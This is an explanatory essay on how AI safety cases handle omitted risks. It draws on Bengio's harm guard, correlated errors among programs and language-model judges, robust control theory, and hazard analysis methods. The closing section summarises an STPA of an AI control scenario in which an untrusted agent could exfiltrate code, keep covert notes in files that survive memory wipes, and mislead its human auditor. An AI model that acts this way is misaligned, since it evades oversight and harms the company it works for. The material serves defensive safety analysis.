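The proposed compromise is for the guard to use the highest estimate among theories that are plausible enough. The guard ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α (alpha) times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories have the following probabilities.

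| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The average chance of harm is about 0.012. With α at 0.01, the guard keeps all three theories and puts the chance at 0.5. With α at 0.05, it drops the third theory and puts the chance at 0.01, which is slightly lower than the average.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the guard's estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that:

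α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory)

If the true theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the developer wants 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.00005. No positive α satisfies the condition if that prior is zero, so there is no guarantee. The guard uses the highest estimate from the theories on its list, but even that estimate is low if they all miss the harm.

The team tested the guard on a simulated agent that chooses among ten actions, any of which can "explode" if its reward is too high. A low α prevented most explosions by blocking almost everything, and a high α blocked little and let many through. The test shows this trade-off, but it can't show how the guard handles an omission, because the agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories that always included the true one.

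Bengio and colleagues discuss what happens when the true theory is not among those listed. For the simplest kind of data, independent draws from one unchanging source, belief settles on the listed theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, as in Bayesian model averaging. This doesn't restore the safety guarantee, because a theory can be the closest overall by predicting ordinary events well and still be wrong about a rare harm. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether a guard could work with partial theories, which might remove the need for one complete and correct theory.

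Later work has mostly kept the requirement or moved it elsewhere:

- *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guard that weighs harm across all plausible interpretations of its instructions. This protects against settling on one bad reading, if the right one is among those it considers.
- Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a certain kind of training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. But they measure harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, and say that their theorems don't settle whether those data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards.
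- *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) still has a guarantee that depends on the prior weight of the true environment, but it makes good use of a very broad prior. An agent that considers every conceivable environment can't rule out that an event it has never seen will lead to the worst possible outcome. If that outcome is bad enough, the agent hands control to a human mentor when something new happens.

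The last idea is the most relevant here because the agent only needs a sign that the situation is new, not a description of the failure. Its weakness is the prior. The standard theoretical example covers essentially every environment a computer could simulate, but no real machine can compute it. A practical version would need a narrower prior, which could leave something out.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

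An organisation can also seek diversity by having several people do the same job independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority of the programs' outputs. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail in only one run in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment, then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

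On 1,255 tests, at least two of the 27 programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so one university's teaching does not explain them. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen.

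Diversity still helped a great deal. According to the published counts, one program failed about 700 times in a million tests on average, while a typical pair failed together about 13 times. A second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 50, though an engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would have expected a factor of about 1,900.

Knight and Leveson warn that the result concerns one small application and doesn't show that N-version programming is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A separate experiment with 20 programs had a milder result. According to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, fewer than 12 percent of its 61 faults were positively correlated, and proper testing would easily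 have caught most of the shared ones. Only two shared faults were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification, which independent programming can't protect against because all the programmers work from the same document.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical systems need. To be 95 percent confident that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, an engineer would need about three billion runs without a joint failure.

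### Language models often make the same mistakes

Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Developers also have language models check one another's work, which, like N-version programming, raises the question of whether their errors are independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. This suggests that better models may not make better independent checks. Shared errors also bias models used as judges, which tend to overrate weaker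 models because they mark a mistake as correct if they would have made the same one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel gains from its size. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

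9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and some of the items are ambiguous, so the figures may not carry over to questions with clear answers.

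The problem also appears in mathematics, where answers are clear. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2 percent). Neither voting among the models nor choosing one model's answer can produce a right answer to those problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2 percent. The exact gap is uncertain because there are so few cases, but Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails.

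An example with two teams of three reviewers and 100 flaws shows why. In both teams, each reviewer misses 50 flaws, and for each pair of reviewers there are 25 flaws that both miss.

| Flaws missed by | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 25 |
| Exactly one reviewer | 75 | 0 |
| Exactly two reviewers | 0 | 75 |
| All three | 25 | 0 |

A manager who compared the reviewers in pairs would think the two teams equally good, but the first team misses 25 flaws and the second misses none.

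Choosing models from different families seems to help less than one would hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. In one set-up, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another, joint acceptance rose slightly. Much of the joint failure comes from each checker's own error rate, so a more accurate checker can be a better choice than a less similar one.

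They also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The developer asks both checkers about a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both checkers accept both claims, both have accepted a false claim. This gives a minimum for the rate of shared errors. The method doesn't catch errors when the checkers' answers are consistent, and two reviewers who have never thought of a failure will usually give consistent answers about it.

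### Several arguments for one conclusion

Suppose a safety case offers two arguments that a system is safe, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, both are wrong 1 time in 10,000. But if half of each argument's risk comes from one shared premise, which has a 1 in 200 chance of being false, both are wrong about 50 times in 10,000, almost always because of that premise. The second argument then halves the risk, whereas an independent one would cut it by a factor of 100.

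DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has this problem because its stealth tests and situational awareness tests both depend on the assumption that severe harm requires both abilities.

To look for shared premises, reviewers can list what each argument would need to still hold if the threat model were incomplete. Two sets of capability tests built from the same list of dangers would probably fail together. A capability test and a fast shutdown procedure are less likely to fail together, because the shutdown doesn't depend on the list, though it works only if operators notice the harm in time. Similarly, five language models that read the same threat model may add less to a review than one engineer who has not seen it and starts from the system itself.

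Developers should be especially careful about multiplying small probabilities. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of 1 in 10 million per year. Four arguments that each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong would meet that limit if they failed independently, because the chance that all four fail would be 1 in 100 million. But if all four rely on a premise that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 1,000.

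## Does robust control protect against what the model leaves out?

Control engineers, who design the systems that keep aircraft level and factory processes steady, can work with a single model instead of averaging several, and ask how far reality could differ from it before the design fails. Economists borrowed the idea for central banks, and some AI researchers want to build it into AI systems. This approach can protect against some failures that nobody has identified, but only if their effects stay within limits that the designers have to set.

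### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

By the 1970s engineers could calculate the best possible controller for a given model using LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control. The designer specifies how the system moves, how noisy it is, and how heavily to penalize errors and control effort, and the method computes the controller with the lowest average penalty. A simpler version, in which the controller measures everything perfectly, stayed stable even if the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out commands) was only a little more than half as strong as the model assumed.

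The full version has to estimate some quantities from noisy sensors. Nobody knew whether it had a similar guarantee until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has none.

Doyle's proof is an example with two variables. Let m be the actuator's true strength divided by the strength in the model, so that m is 1 if the model is right. The system can be stable only if:

m < 1 + 1 / (d × f)

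The setting d grows with the noise the designer assumes in the system, and f grows with the weight the designer puts on accuracy. With d and f both at 1, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is about 6 percent stronger than the model assumes. With both at 10,000, it becomes unstable if the actuator is just 0.01 percent stronger. Many engineers had thought that raising these settings made a controller less sensitive to errors.

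The controller in the example is the best one for its model, but the calculation doesn't allow for a stronger actuator because the model doesn't contain one.

### How much error a feedback loop can tolerate

The remedy is to state how wrong the model might be and to require the system to stay stable for every error within that bound. The bound usually depends on frequency, because engineers tend to know a system's response to slow signals better than its response to fast ones. Suppose a machine reacts a tenth of a second later than its model predicts. The delay causes a relative error of 10 percent for a signal that repeats every 6.3 seconds and 96 percent for one that repeats every 0.63 seconds.

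Let W be the largest relative error the designer expects at some frequency. Let T be the closed-loop response at that frequency, meaning the size of the output's swing divided by the size of the commanded swing while the controller is running. If the system is stable when the model is exactly right, it is also stable for every error within the bound if, at every frequency:

W × T < 1

Engineers call this the small-gain condition. A model error creates a disturbance that travels around the feedback loop and comes back multiplied by at most W × T. If T is 1.25 and the model is off by 70 percent, the product is 0.875, so the disturbance shrinks on every trip. If the model is off by 90 percent, the product is 1.125 and the disturbance can grow. The loop therefore tolerates a relative error of up to 1/1.25, or 80 percent, at that frequency.

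Where T is 0.01, the loop tolerates an error of up to 100 times the model's response. Engineers therefore make controllers respond weakly to fast signals, where they trust the model least.

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, prove that the small-gain condition is exact for this kind of bound. If a loop violates it, some error within the bound makes the loop unstable. They also point out that the bound admits models of any complexity, including ones with many more variables than the designer's. The condition can therefore cover missing variables that nobody has thought of. For example, a crane's designer doesn't have to list how the cable swings or the frame bends, as long as the combined effect on the crane's response stays below W.

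In its simplest form, the guarantee holds only if the designer's model already includes every way the system can run away by itself, as a pencil balanced on its tip does. Dahleh and colleagues describe other forms that relax this requirement. Engineers must also supply W. They can measure the system's response at many frequencies, repeat the experiment several times, and choose a W large enough to cover all the results. But the experiments capture only the effects present at the time, so ten years of wear could push the error outside the bound.

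The approach can also be too cautious, because the bound usually includes many errors that could never happen. Handling all of them can make the controller slower than it needs to be.

### Stability proofs that assumed too much

Adaptive controllers adjust their own settings as they run. In the late 1970s, theorists proved that several kinds were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) points out that all the proofs assumed the designer knew the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect. Real systems always have some fast behaviour that the model leaves out, so nobody knows this number exactly.

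They simulated a controller designed for a system with one slow lag. The simulated system also had a fast, heavily damped response that the designer's model left out. They gave the controller a constant command and added a small, regular disturbance. The output appeared to settle into a steady ripple, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the system became unstable.

The time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance at the output. A disturbance one tenth as large would take 100 times as long to cause a failure, so the system could easily pass a short test. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. The proofs were mathematically correct, but they relied on assumptions that no physical system met.

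Engineers have since found partial remedies, such as pausing the adaptation when the signals carry too little information. They have also made the example a standard test, and have run it in flight on a small unmanned aircraft with unmodelled behaviour added on purpose. But a later MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes obtaining meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem. It offers a solution for one class of systems, in which the controller can measure every state variable.

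An AI developer that keeps retraining its monitors on recent logs is also running an adaptive loop. A steady alarm rate would not prove that the monitors still work, just as the steady ripple did not prove that the controller was stable.

### Planning for the worst nearby model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control for decisions such as setting interest rates. The planner starts with a reference model, P₀, which is her single best guess. She then chooses the policy a that does best against the worst model within a certain distance:

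max over a of [ min over P of E_P(U(a)) ], where D(P‖P₀) ≤ η

U measures how good the outcome is, and E_P is the average under model P. D is relative entropy, the same measure that determines which model ends up with the most weight in Bayesian averaging. The planner considers only models within a radius η (eta) of the reference model.

*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) compares this rule with an older one from the statistician Abraham Wald, under which the planner prepares for the worst possible outcome regardless of the evidence. Watson and Holmes consider Wald's rule extremely pessimistic. The radius makes the planner less pessimistic by excluding models too far from her best guess. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) describes the problem as a game against an opponent who tries to make the policy fail, and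 shows how several versions of the game are related.

Suppose the reference model gives a disaster a probability p of 1 in a million per period, and the radius is 0.1. If another model gives the disaster a probability q, the relative entropy between the two models is:

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The largest q that keeps D within 0.1 is about 0.012, so the planner must prepare for a disaster with a probability of about 1.2 percent, 12,000 times her best guess.

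Whether this is sensible or absurd depends on the radius, which *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) says "has to be chosen by hand". *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent) suggests using detection-error probabilities to guide the choice, so as to guard against models that the available data could not reliably distinguish from the reference model.

To calculate the detection-error probability, the planner imagines a test that picks whichever of two models makes the data more probable. She works out how often the test would be wrong if the reference model were true and if the alternative were true, then averages the two rates. Two identical models would give 50 percent, the same as guessing.

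Suppose the planner has data for 100 periods. In the disaster example, the test picks the reference model if there has been no disaster and the alternative if there has been one. The test is almost always right if the reference model is true, but if the alternative is true, there is a 30 percent chance that no disaster occurs in 100 periods and the test is wrong. The detection-error probability, which is the average of these two error rates, is therefore about 15 percent. A planner who wants to guard against any model with an error probability above 10 percent should include this one. With 400 periods of data, the error probability falls to 0.4 percent, and she could reasonably choose a smaller radius.

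### Why zero stays zero

The table shows how far a radius of 0.1 can raise the probability of a disaster.

| Probability in the reference model | Highest probability within the radius |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 percent |
| 1 in a million | 1.2 percent |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7 percent |
| Zero | Zero |

The starting probability matters little, as long as it isn't zero. A planner who wrongly puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion instead of one in a million will prepare for it almost as well. But if she puts it at zero, the term ln(q/p) is infinite for any q above zero, so no finite radius is large enough to include a model in which the disaster can happen.

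This restriction is called absolute continuity. A model P is absolutely continuous with respect to the reference model P₀ if everything that is impossible under P₀ is also impossible under P. Relative entropy is infinite for any model that violates this condition. The opponent in Hansen and Sargent's game can change the odds of anything that is possible under the reference model, but cannot add a new possibility.

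Breuer and Csiszár raise this objection to their own method. They don't think it is a serious obstacle in practice, because an analyst can add models whose expected values are close to those of models already in the set. That works when, for example, the true distribution moves in small steps and the reference model treats it as continuous. It doesn't help with a new kind of disaster, because a disaster that matters would change the expected loss considerably.

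In Breuer and Csiszár's setting, a bank decides which random events affect the value of its portfolio before anyone chooses a radius, and it usually tries to keep the list short. If the bank leaves out a week-long exchange closure, even a very large radius won't bring that event into the calculation.

Robust control can protect against dependencies the model omits between events it does include. In the building with two pumps, the engineer put the chance of a joint failure at 1 in 10,000, when the true figure was 11 in 10,000. The relative entropy between the true model and hers is only about 0.0016, so a radius of 0.1 easily includes the true model, even if she doesn't know about the cable. But the same radius makes her too cautious, because she has to prepare for a joint failure rate of about 2.3 percent, some 20 times the true rate.

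A central bank that applies the method to a standard small model of inflation and output mainly guards against shocks that last longer than the model assumes. This is reasonable, but the model has no banks, so the method's worst case cannot include a bank run.

### Distances that can reach new outcomes

Breuer and Csiszár note that some alternatives to relative entropy allow outcomes that the reference model leaves out, but these measures put every distribution that shares no outcomes with the reference model at the same distance from it. Among these distributions, a small shift from the reference model therefore counts as much as a large one.

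Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It measures the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose a valve's position runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), and the reference model allows only those two positions. Moving 2 percent of the probability from "open" to "jammed halfway" takes 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 units of work. A Wasserstein radius of 0.01 therefore includes a valve that jams halfway 2 percent of the time, which no relative-entropy radius can do.

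But the engineer must have described the valve's position as a number between 0 and 1. If her model contains only the labels "open" and "closed", it has no half-open position to move probability to. She must also say how bad a half-open valve would be. If her table of losses leaves that entry at zero, the worst case will leave out jammed valves even though the set includes them. If the real danger is corrosion, which isn't a variable in the model, moving probability along the scale of valve positions will not add it.

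The radius also limits how likely a distant outcome can be. With a radius of 0.01, an outcome 1,000 units away from anything in the reference model can have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. This limit is sensible for small measurement errors, but an unforeseen disaster may be far from anything in the model and still be fairly likely.

### When every listed model may be wrong

A planner may have several serious models and suspect that none of them is right. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call the serious ones "structured models", because each has a scientific or practical rationale. Around them they place a "protective belt" of unstructured models, which have no rationale of their own and serve only to show what could happen if the structured ones are wrong. The best-known version of their rule gives each plan this value:

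value = min over P of [ E_P(U) + λ × D(P‖nearest structured model) ]

The second term penalizes distant models, so they count for less. A low λ (lambda) means that the planner strongly fears that her models are wrong. If λ is infinite, she considers only the structured models.

Suppose a plan could cause a loss of 100, and two structured models put the probability at 1 percent and 3 percent. A planner who trusts her list of models would use the higher figure and count an expected loss of 3. If she also guards against models outside the list, with λ at 50, the worst model in the belt puts the probability at about 19 percent, and the plan counts as a loss of 8.8 after the penalty. She might then pay up to 8.8, rather than 3, for a safeguard that removes the risk.

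If both structured models give the loss a probability of zero, the belt adds no protection against it. The general rule also allows other measures of distance, but those that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call divergences, including relative entropy, give an infinite penalty to anything that every structured model rules out.

Hansen and Sargent's later paper, *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, distinguishes a planner's doubt about how to weight her models from her doubt about what each model predicts, and then combines the two. Similarly, a safety reviewer might not know which of two threat models to believe, or she might think that both underestimate the harm an AI could do.

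*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. It shows that averaging this measure over several models can make a planner less cautious as her uncertainty about the models grows. The paper's alternative takes the worst case over a set of models that shrinks as evidence accumulates. It adds a separate step for the possibility that all the models are wrong, but that step is based on relative entropy, so it cannot raise a probability of zero either.

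### AI systems that reason with sets of models

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an AI could learn and act when none of the complete hypotheses it considers is true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed it since 2020. An AI is a small part of the world it acts in, so it cannot hold a complete and accurate model of that world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the AI might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, it might be that an alarm always sounds within a minute of overheating, with everything else left unspecified.

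Mathematically, such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which the alarm works as described. The AI chooses the policy whose worst-case result across this set is best. If the hypothesis is true, the AI will do at least as well as that worst case, whatever else happens. Bengio and colleagues left open whether their guard against harmful actions could use partial theories, and such sets are one way to make those theories precise.

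A partial hypothesis is much more likely to be true than a complete one, but the guarantee still holds only if at least one of the AI's hypotheses is true. A hypothesis that leaves almost everything open is very likely to be true, but the worst case may then be equally terrible for every policy, which gives the AI no reason to prefer one over another. In the basic theory, the AI's losses also depend only on what it does and observes, so harm that never reaches its sensors doesn't count. In 2024 and 2025, Kosoy and Appel proved limits on how much some learners of this kind lose while they find out which hypothesis to rely on, but these learners are idealised and far from a working AI system.

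The Guaranteed Safe AI programme, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), aims for proofs about practical systems. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model is supposed to allow for unknown probabilities as well as known ones, for example by including a range of possible reaction rates in a chemical plant. A proof could then show that the pressure stays below a limit for every rate in the range.

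If the world model leaves out corrosion, the proof doesn't cover a leak caused by corrosion. Andrew Dickson argued more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to descriptions of the world, not the world itself, and that sufficiently accurate descriptions of things like human bodies are not coming soon. His argument seems right for many of the largest threats, though less so for a power grid or a chip, whose behaviour engineers already describe in detail.

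Supporters can partly answer the criticism with a monitor that compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions and switches to a simple backup controller when the two disagree. This protects against a missing variable if its effects reach the sensors in time to act. The British research agency ARIA began funding tools for this kind of work in 2024, under the name Safeguarded AI. Building the world model still looks like the hardest part, because it requires knowing what to include, which is a different skill from proving things about the model.

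### What a margin would mean for a safety case

The methods differ in which omissions they can cover.

| Method | Missing variable | Missing link | Missing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-gain condition | Yes, if its effect on the system's response stays within the bound | Yes, on the same condition | No, because the only failure it considers is instability |
| Relative-entropy radius | Partly: it can change the odds of listed outcomes | Yes, within the radius | No |
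| Wasserstein radius | Partly, as above | Yes, within the radius | Yes, if the model has a scale that includes it and a loss for it |
| Infra-Bayesian hypotheses | Yes, if a true hypothesis limits the damage | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the AI can observe it and counts it as a loss |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Only if the world model allows for its effects | Only if the world model allows for it | Only if the specification also forbids it |

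The simplest margin for a safety case is the amount of unlisted risk it can tolerate. In the example with three listed pathways, the argued risk after testing was 0.0003 and the regulator's limit was 0.001, so the system meets the limit as long as everything missing from the list adds less than 0.0007. Like the 80 percent in the control example, this margin can be calculated without knowing what is missing, but it doesn't show that the missing risk is small enough. A developer would need separate evidence for that, just as an engineer has to measure W. In the example, the unlisted pathway added 0.01, about 14 times the margin.

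Reviewers could also recalculate the risk with a relative-entropy radius. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case risk in the same example is 5.2 percent before testing and 2.8 percent afterwards. Testing cuts the argued risk tenfold but the worst-case risk by less than half, which more realistically reflects what the tests achieved. Both worst-case figures are far above the limit of 0.1 percent, and the system meets that limit only if the radius is below about 0.0005. A developer who cannot defend a radius that small has not shown that the system is safe enough.

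Control engineers also make their systems respond weakly where they trust the model least. Similarly, an AI developer can give the AI less freedom in the areas the developer's threat model covers worst, for example by requiring a person to approve every change to a critical system. This increases the margin without anyone having to identify the failures the model leaves out, provided that the approval process works.

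None of these margins protects against a failure to which the safety case assigns zero probability. DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires stealth implies that severe harm without stealth has a probability of zero, and a relative-entropy radius of any size would leave that probability at zero. If DeepMind had claimed that such harm has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, reviewers could have asked for evidence for that number and checked whether the conclusion still held with a larger one.

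## Which methods of hazard analysis search beyond the existing list?

A safety case can give a failure a probability only after someone has listed it. Engineers in older industries build the list with hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic method.

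### Four ways to generate hazards

The four common methods have different starting points, so they tend to miss different hazards. In the building with two pumps and one shared cable, suppose the pumps feed the sprinklers.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a machine or the steps of a process. For each one, a team asks how it could fail, why, and what would follow. When the team reaches the cable, it has to trace everything the cable feeds, so it has a good chance of noticing that both pumps would stop. The team is less likely to notice an accident in which every part works. If a caretaker closes a valve for repairs and forgets to reopen it, nothing on the parts list has failed. Hospitals therefore usually analyse steps instead of parts. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites a finding that errors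 in radiotherapy come more often from workflow than from equipment or software.

The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that these scores only rank failures, so multiplying them makes no sense. A failure scored 3, 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first result but only 24 to the second. A team can therefore find a serious hazard and still rank it too low to act on.

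A fault tree starts from an accident that the engineer chooses, such as "no water reaches the sprinklers". This is a good way to find the cable, because the engineer has to ask what could stop both pumps. But the tree covers only the accident at the top. If the sprinklers could also go off without a fire and flood a hospital ward, somebody has to think of that accident and draw another tree for it.

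In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team divides the design into sections and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to what should happen in each. "More pressure" might suggest a burst pipe, and "late flow" a fire that has already spread. The guide words help the team consider deviations that nobody had thought of, but only in things the drawings show, so the study would miss boxes that tenants have stacked up to the sprinkler heads.

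*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, which concerns connected cars, groups these three methods together as analyses of how components fail. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which the components work but somebody controls them badly. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, is a co-author of its handbook. An STPA has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, and the hazards (states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions).
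2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For every command, ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out why each one might happen, for example because the controller has a false belief about the system.

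In the sprinkler building, the question about duration leads analysts to the valve the caretaker closed. It probably stayed closed because his control panel shows whether the pumps have power but not whether the valve is open, so analysts also identify the valve's position as a missing variable.

FMEA and HAZOP mostly work forwards from a fault to its effects, so they can reveal an outcome that nobody had listed. Fault trees and STPA work backwards from an outcome somebody has already chosen. They are better at finding causes and links, but depend heavily on that choice. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, lists four losses: harm to the patient from treatment, harm to other people, damage to equipment, and damage to the department's reputation. It also lists the hazard that adapting the treatment brings the patient no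 benefit. None of the four losses covers a treatment that doesn't help, and the analysis links this hazard only to the department's reputation.

### What two methods find on the same system

Healthcare has the best data on how far the methods agree. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two of them at a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff spent six hours on HFMEA, a healthcare version of FMEA. Another five, from the same mix of professions, spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a brainstorm in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong. Both groups had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the service's tasks.

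| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other group | 33 | 42 |

(The matches are uneven because one group sometimes split a risk that the other treated as a single item.)

The groups also disagreed about serious risks. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to investigate further. The SWIFT list had no full match for any of them, and no match at all for seven.

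Some of this disagreement probably comes from the people rather than the methods. In an earlier study that Potts and colleagues describe, two teams applied ordinary FMEA to the same process and identified only a few of the same risks. A second team may therefore find about as many additional risks as a second method would.

The risks that both groups missed are more worrying. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. The task diagram covered only work that the service controlled, so no step in it prompted either group to ask about this communication. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that analysts of AI systems may make the same mistake by drawing the boundary around the algorithm and leaving out the people and organisations that use it.

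The HFMEA group raised the broad problem of whether patients understand their treatment, but "parked" it because it didn't fit the process. Its list included one narrow version of the problem, failing to make sure that the patient understands a new dose. Nine of the ten participants still thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Potts and colleagues recommend recording every issue that seems out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change. This takes almost no effort, and an AI company could do it too.

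Comparing a single analysis with real incidents gives a rough idea of how much it misses. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams apply FMEA to the use of two antibiotics, then checked the results against 22 incidents staff had reported over the previous three years. The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of them. Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that an FMEA at a British radiotherapy centre failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents.

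Missing the omitted dose was an ordinary oversight. Applying the guide word "no" to the step "give the dose" would have revealed it, and the teams could also have found it in the hospital's own incident file. The missing communication between services was a structural omission, because the diagram had no place for it, and running a second method on the same diagram didn't help.

The evidence that STPA does better than older methods is mixed. Sulaman compared STPA with FMEA on the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, while *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* reports only that STPA and FMEA can identify different causes.

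*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) examined electric aircraft that take off vertically. It identified 317 unsafe control actions and studied 110 of them in depth. The analysis produced 124 high-priority safety requirements, 56 of which addressed gaps in existing aviation rules, policies or procedures. STPA can therefore go beyond an existing list. But regulators presumably wrote most of those rules with other aircraft in mind, so another careful method might have found many of the same gaps.

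### STPA on a frontier AI system

Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from a safety case sketch that Korbak and colleagues published in 2025. In the scenario, an AI company gives an AI agent, which may not be trustworthy, access to confidential code so that it can run research experiments. Other AI models and a human auditor check its work. A blue team of developers maintains the safeguards and can shut the agent down. The danger is that the agent will send the code out of the company.

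Mylius began with six losses and took 18 hazards from an existing threat model. He then followed one loss (stolen intellectual property) and one hazard (the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders). He drew the diagram of controllers, asked the four questions about each command, and worked out detailed scenarios for four of the unsafe control actions.

In one scenario, a command wipes the agent's memory between tasks so that it cannot build up knowledge for an attack in stages. But the agent can also edit some of the company's files, and it could leave itself notes that survive the wipe by making small changes to them. A threat model might easily include both memory and file access without connecting them. In another scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor that suspicious work is harmless.

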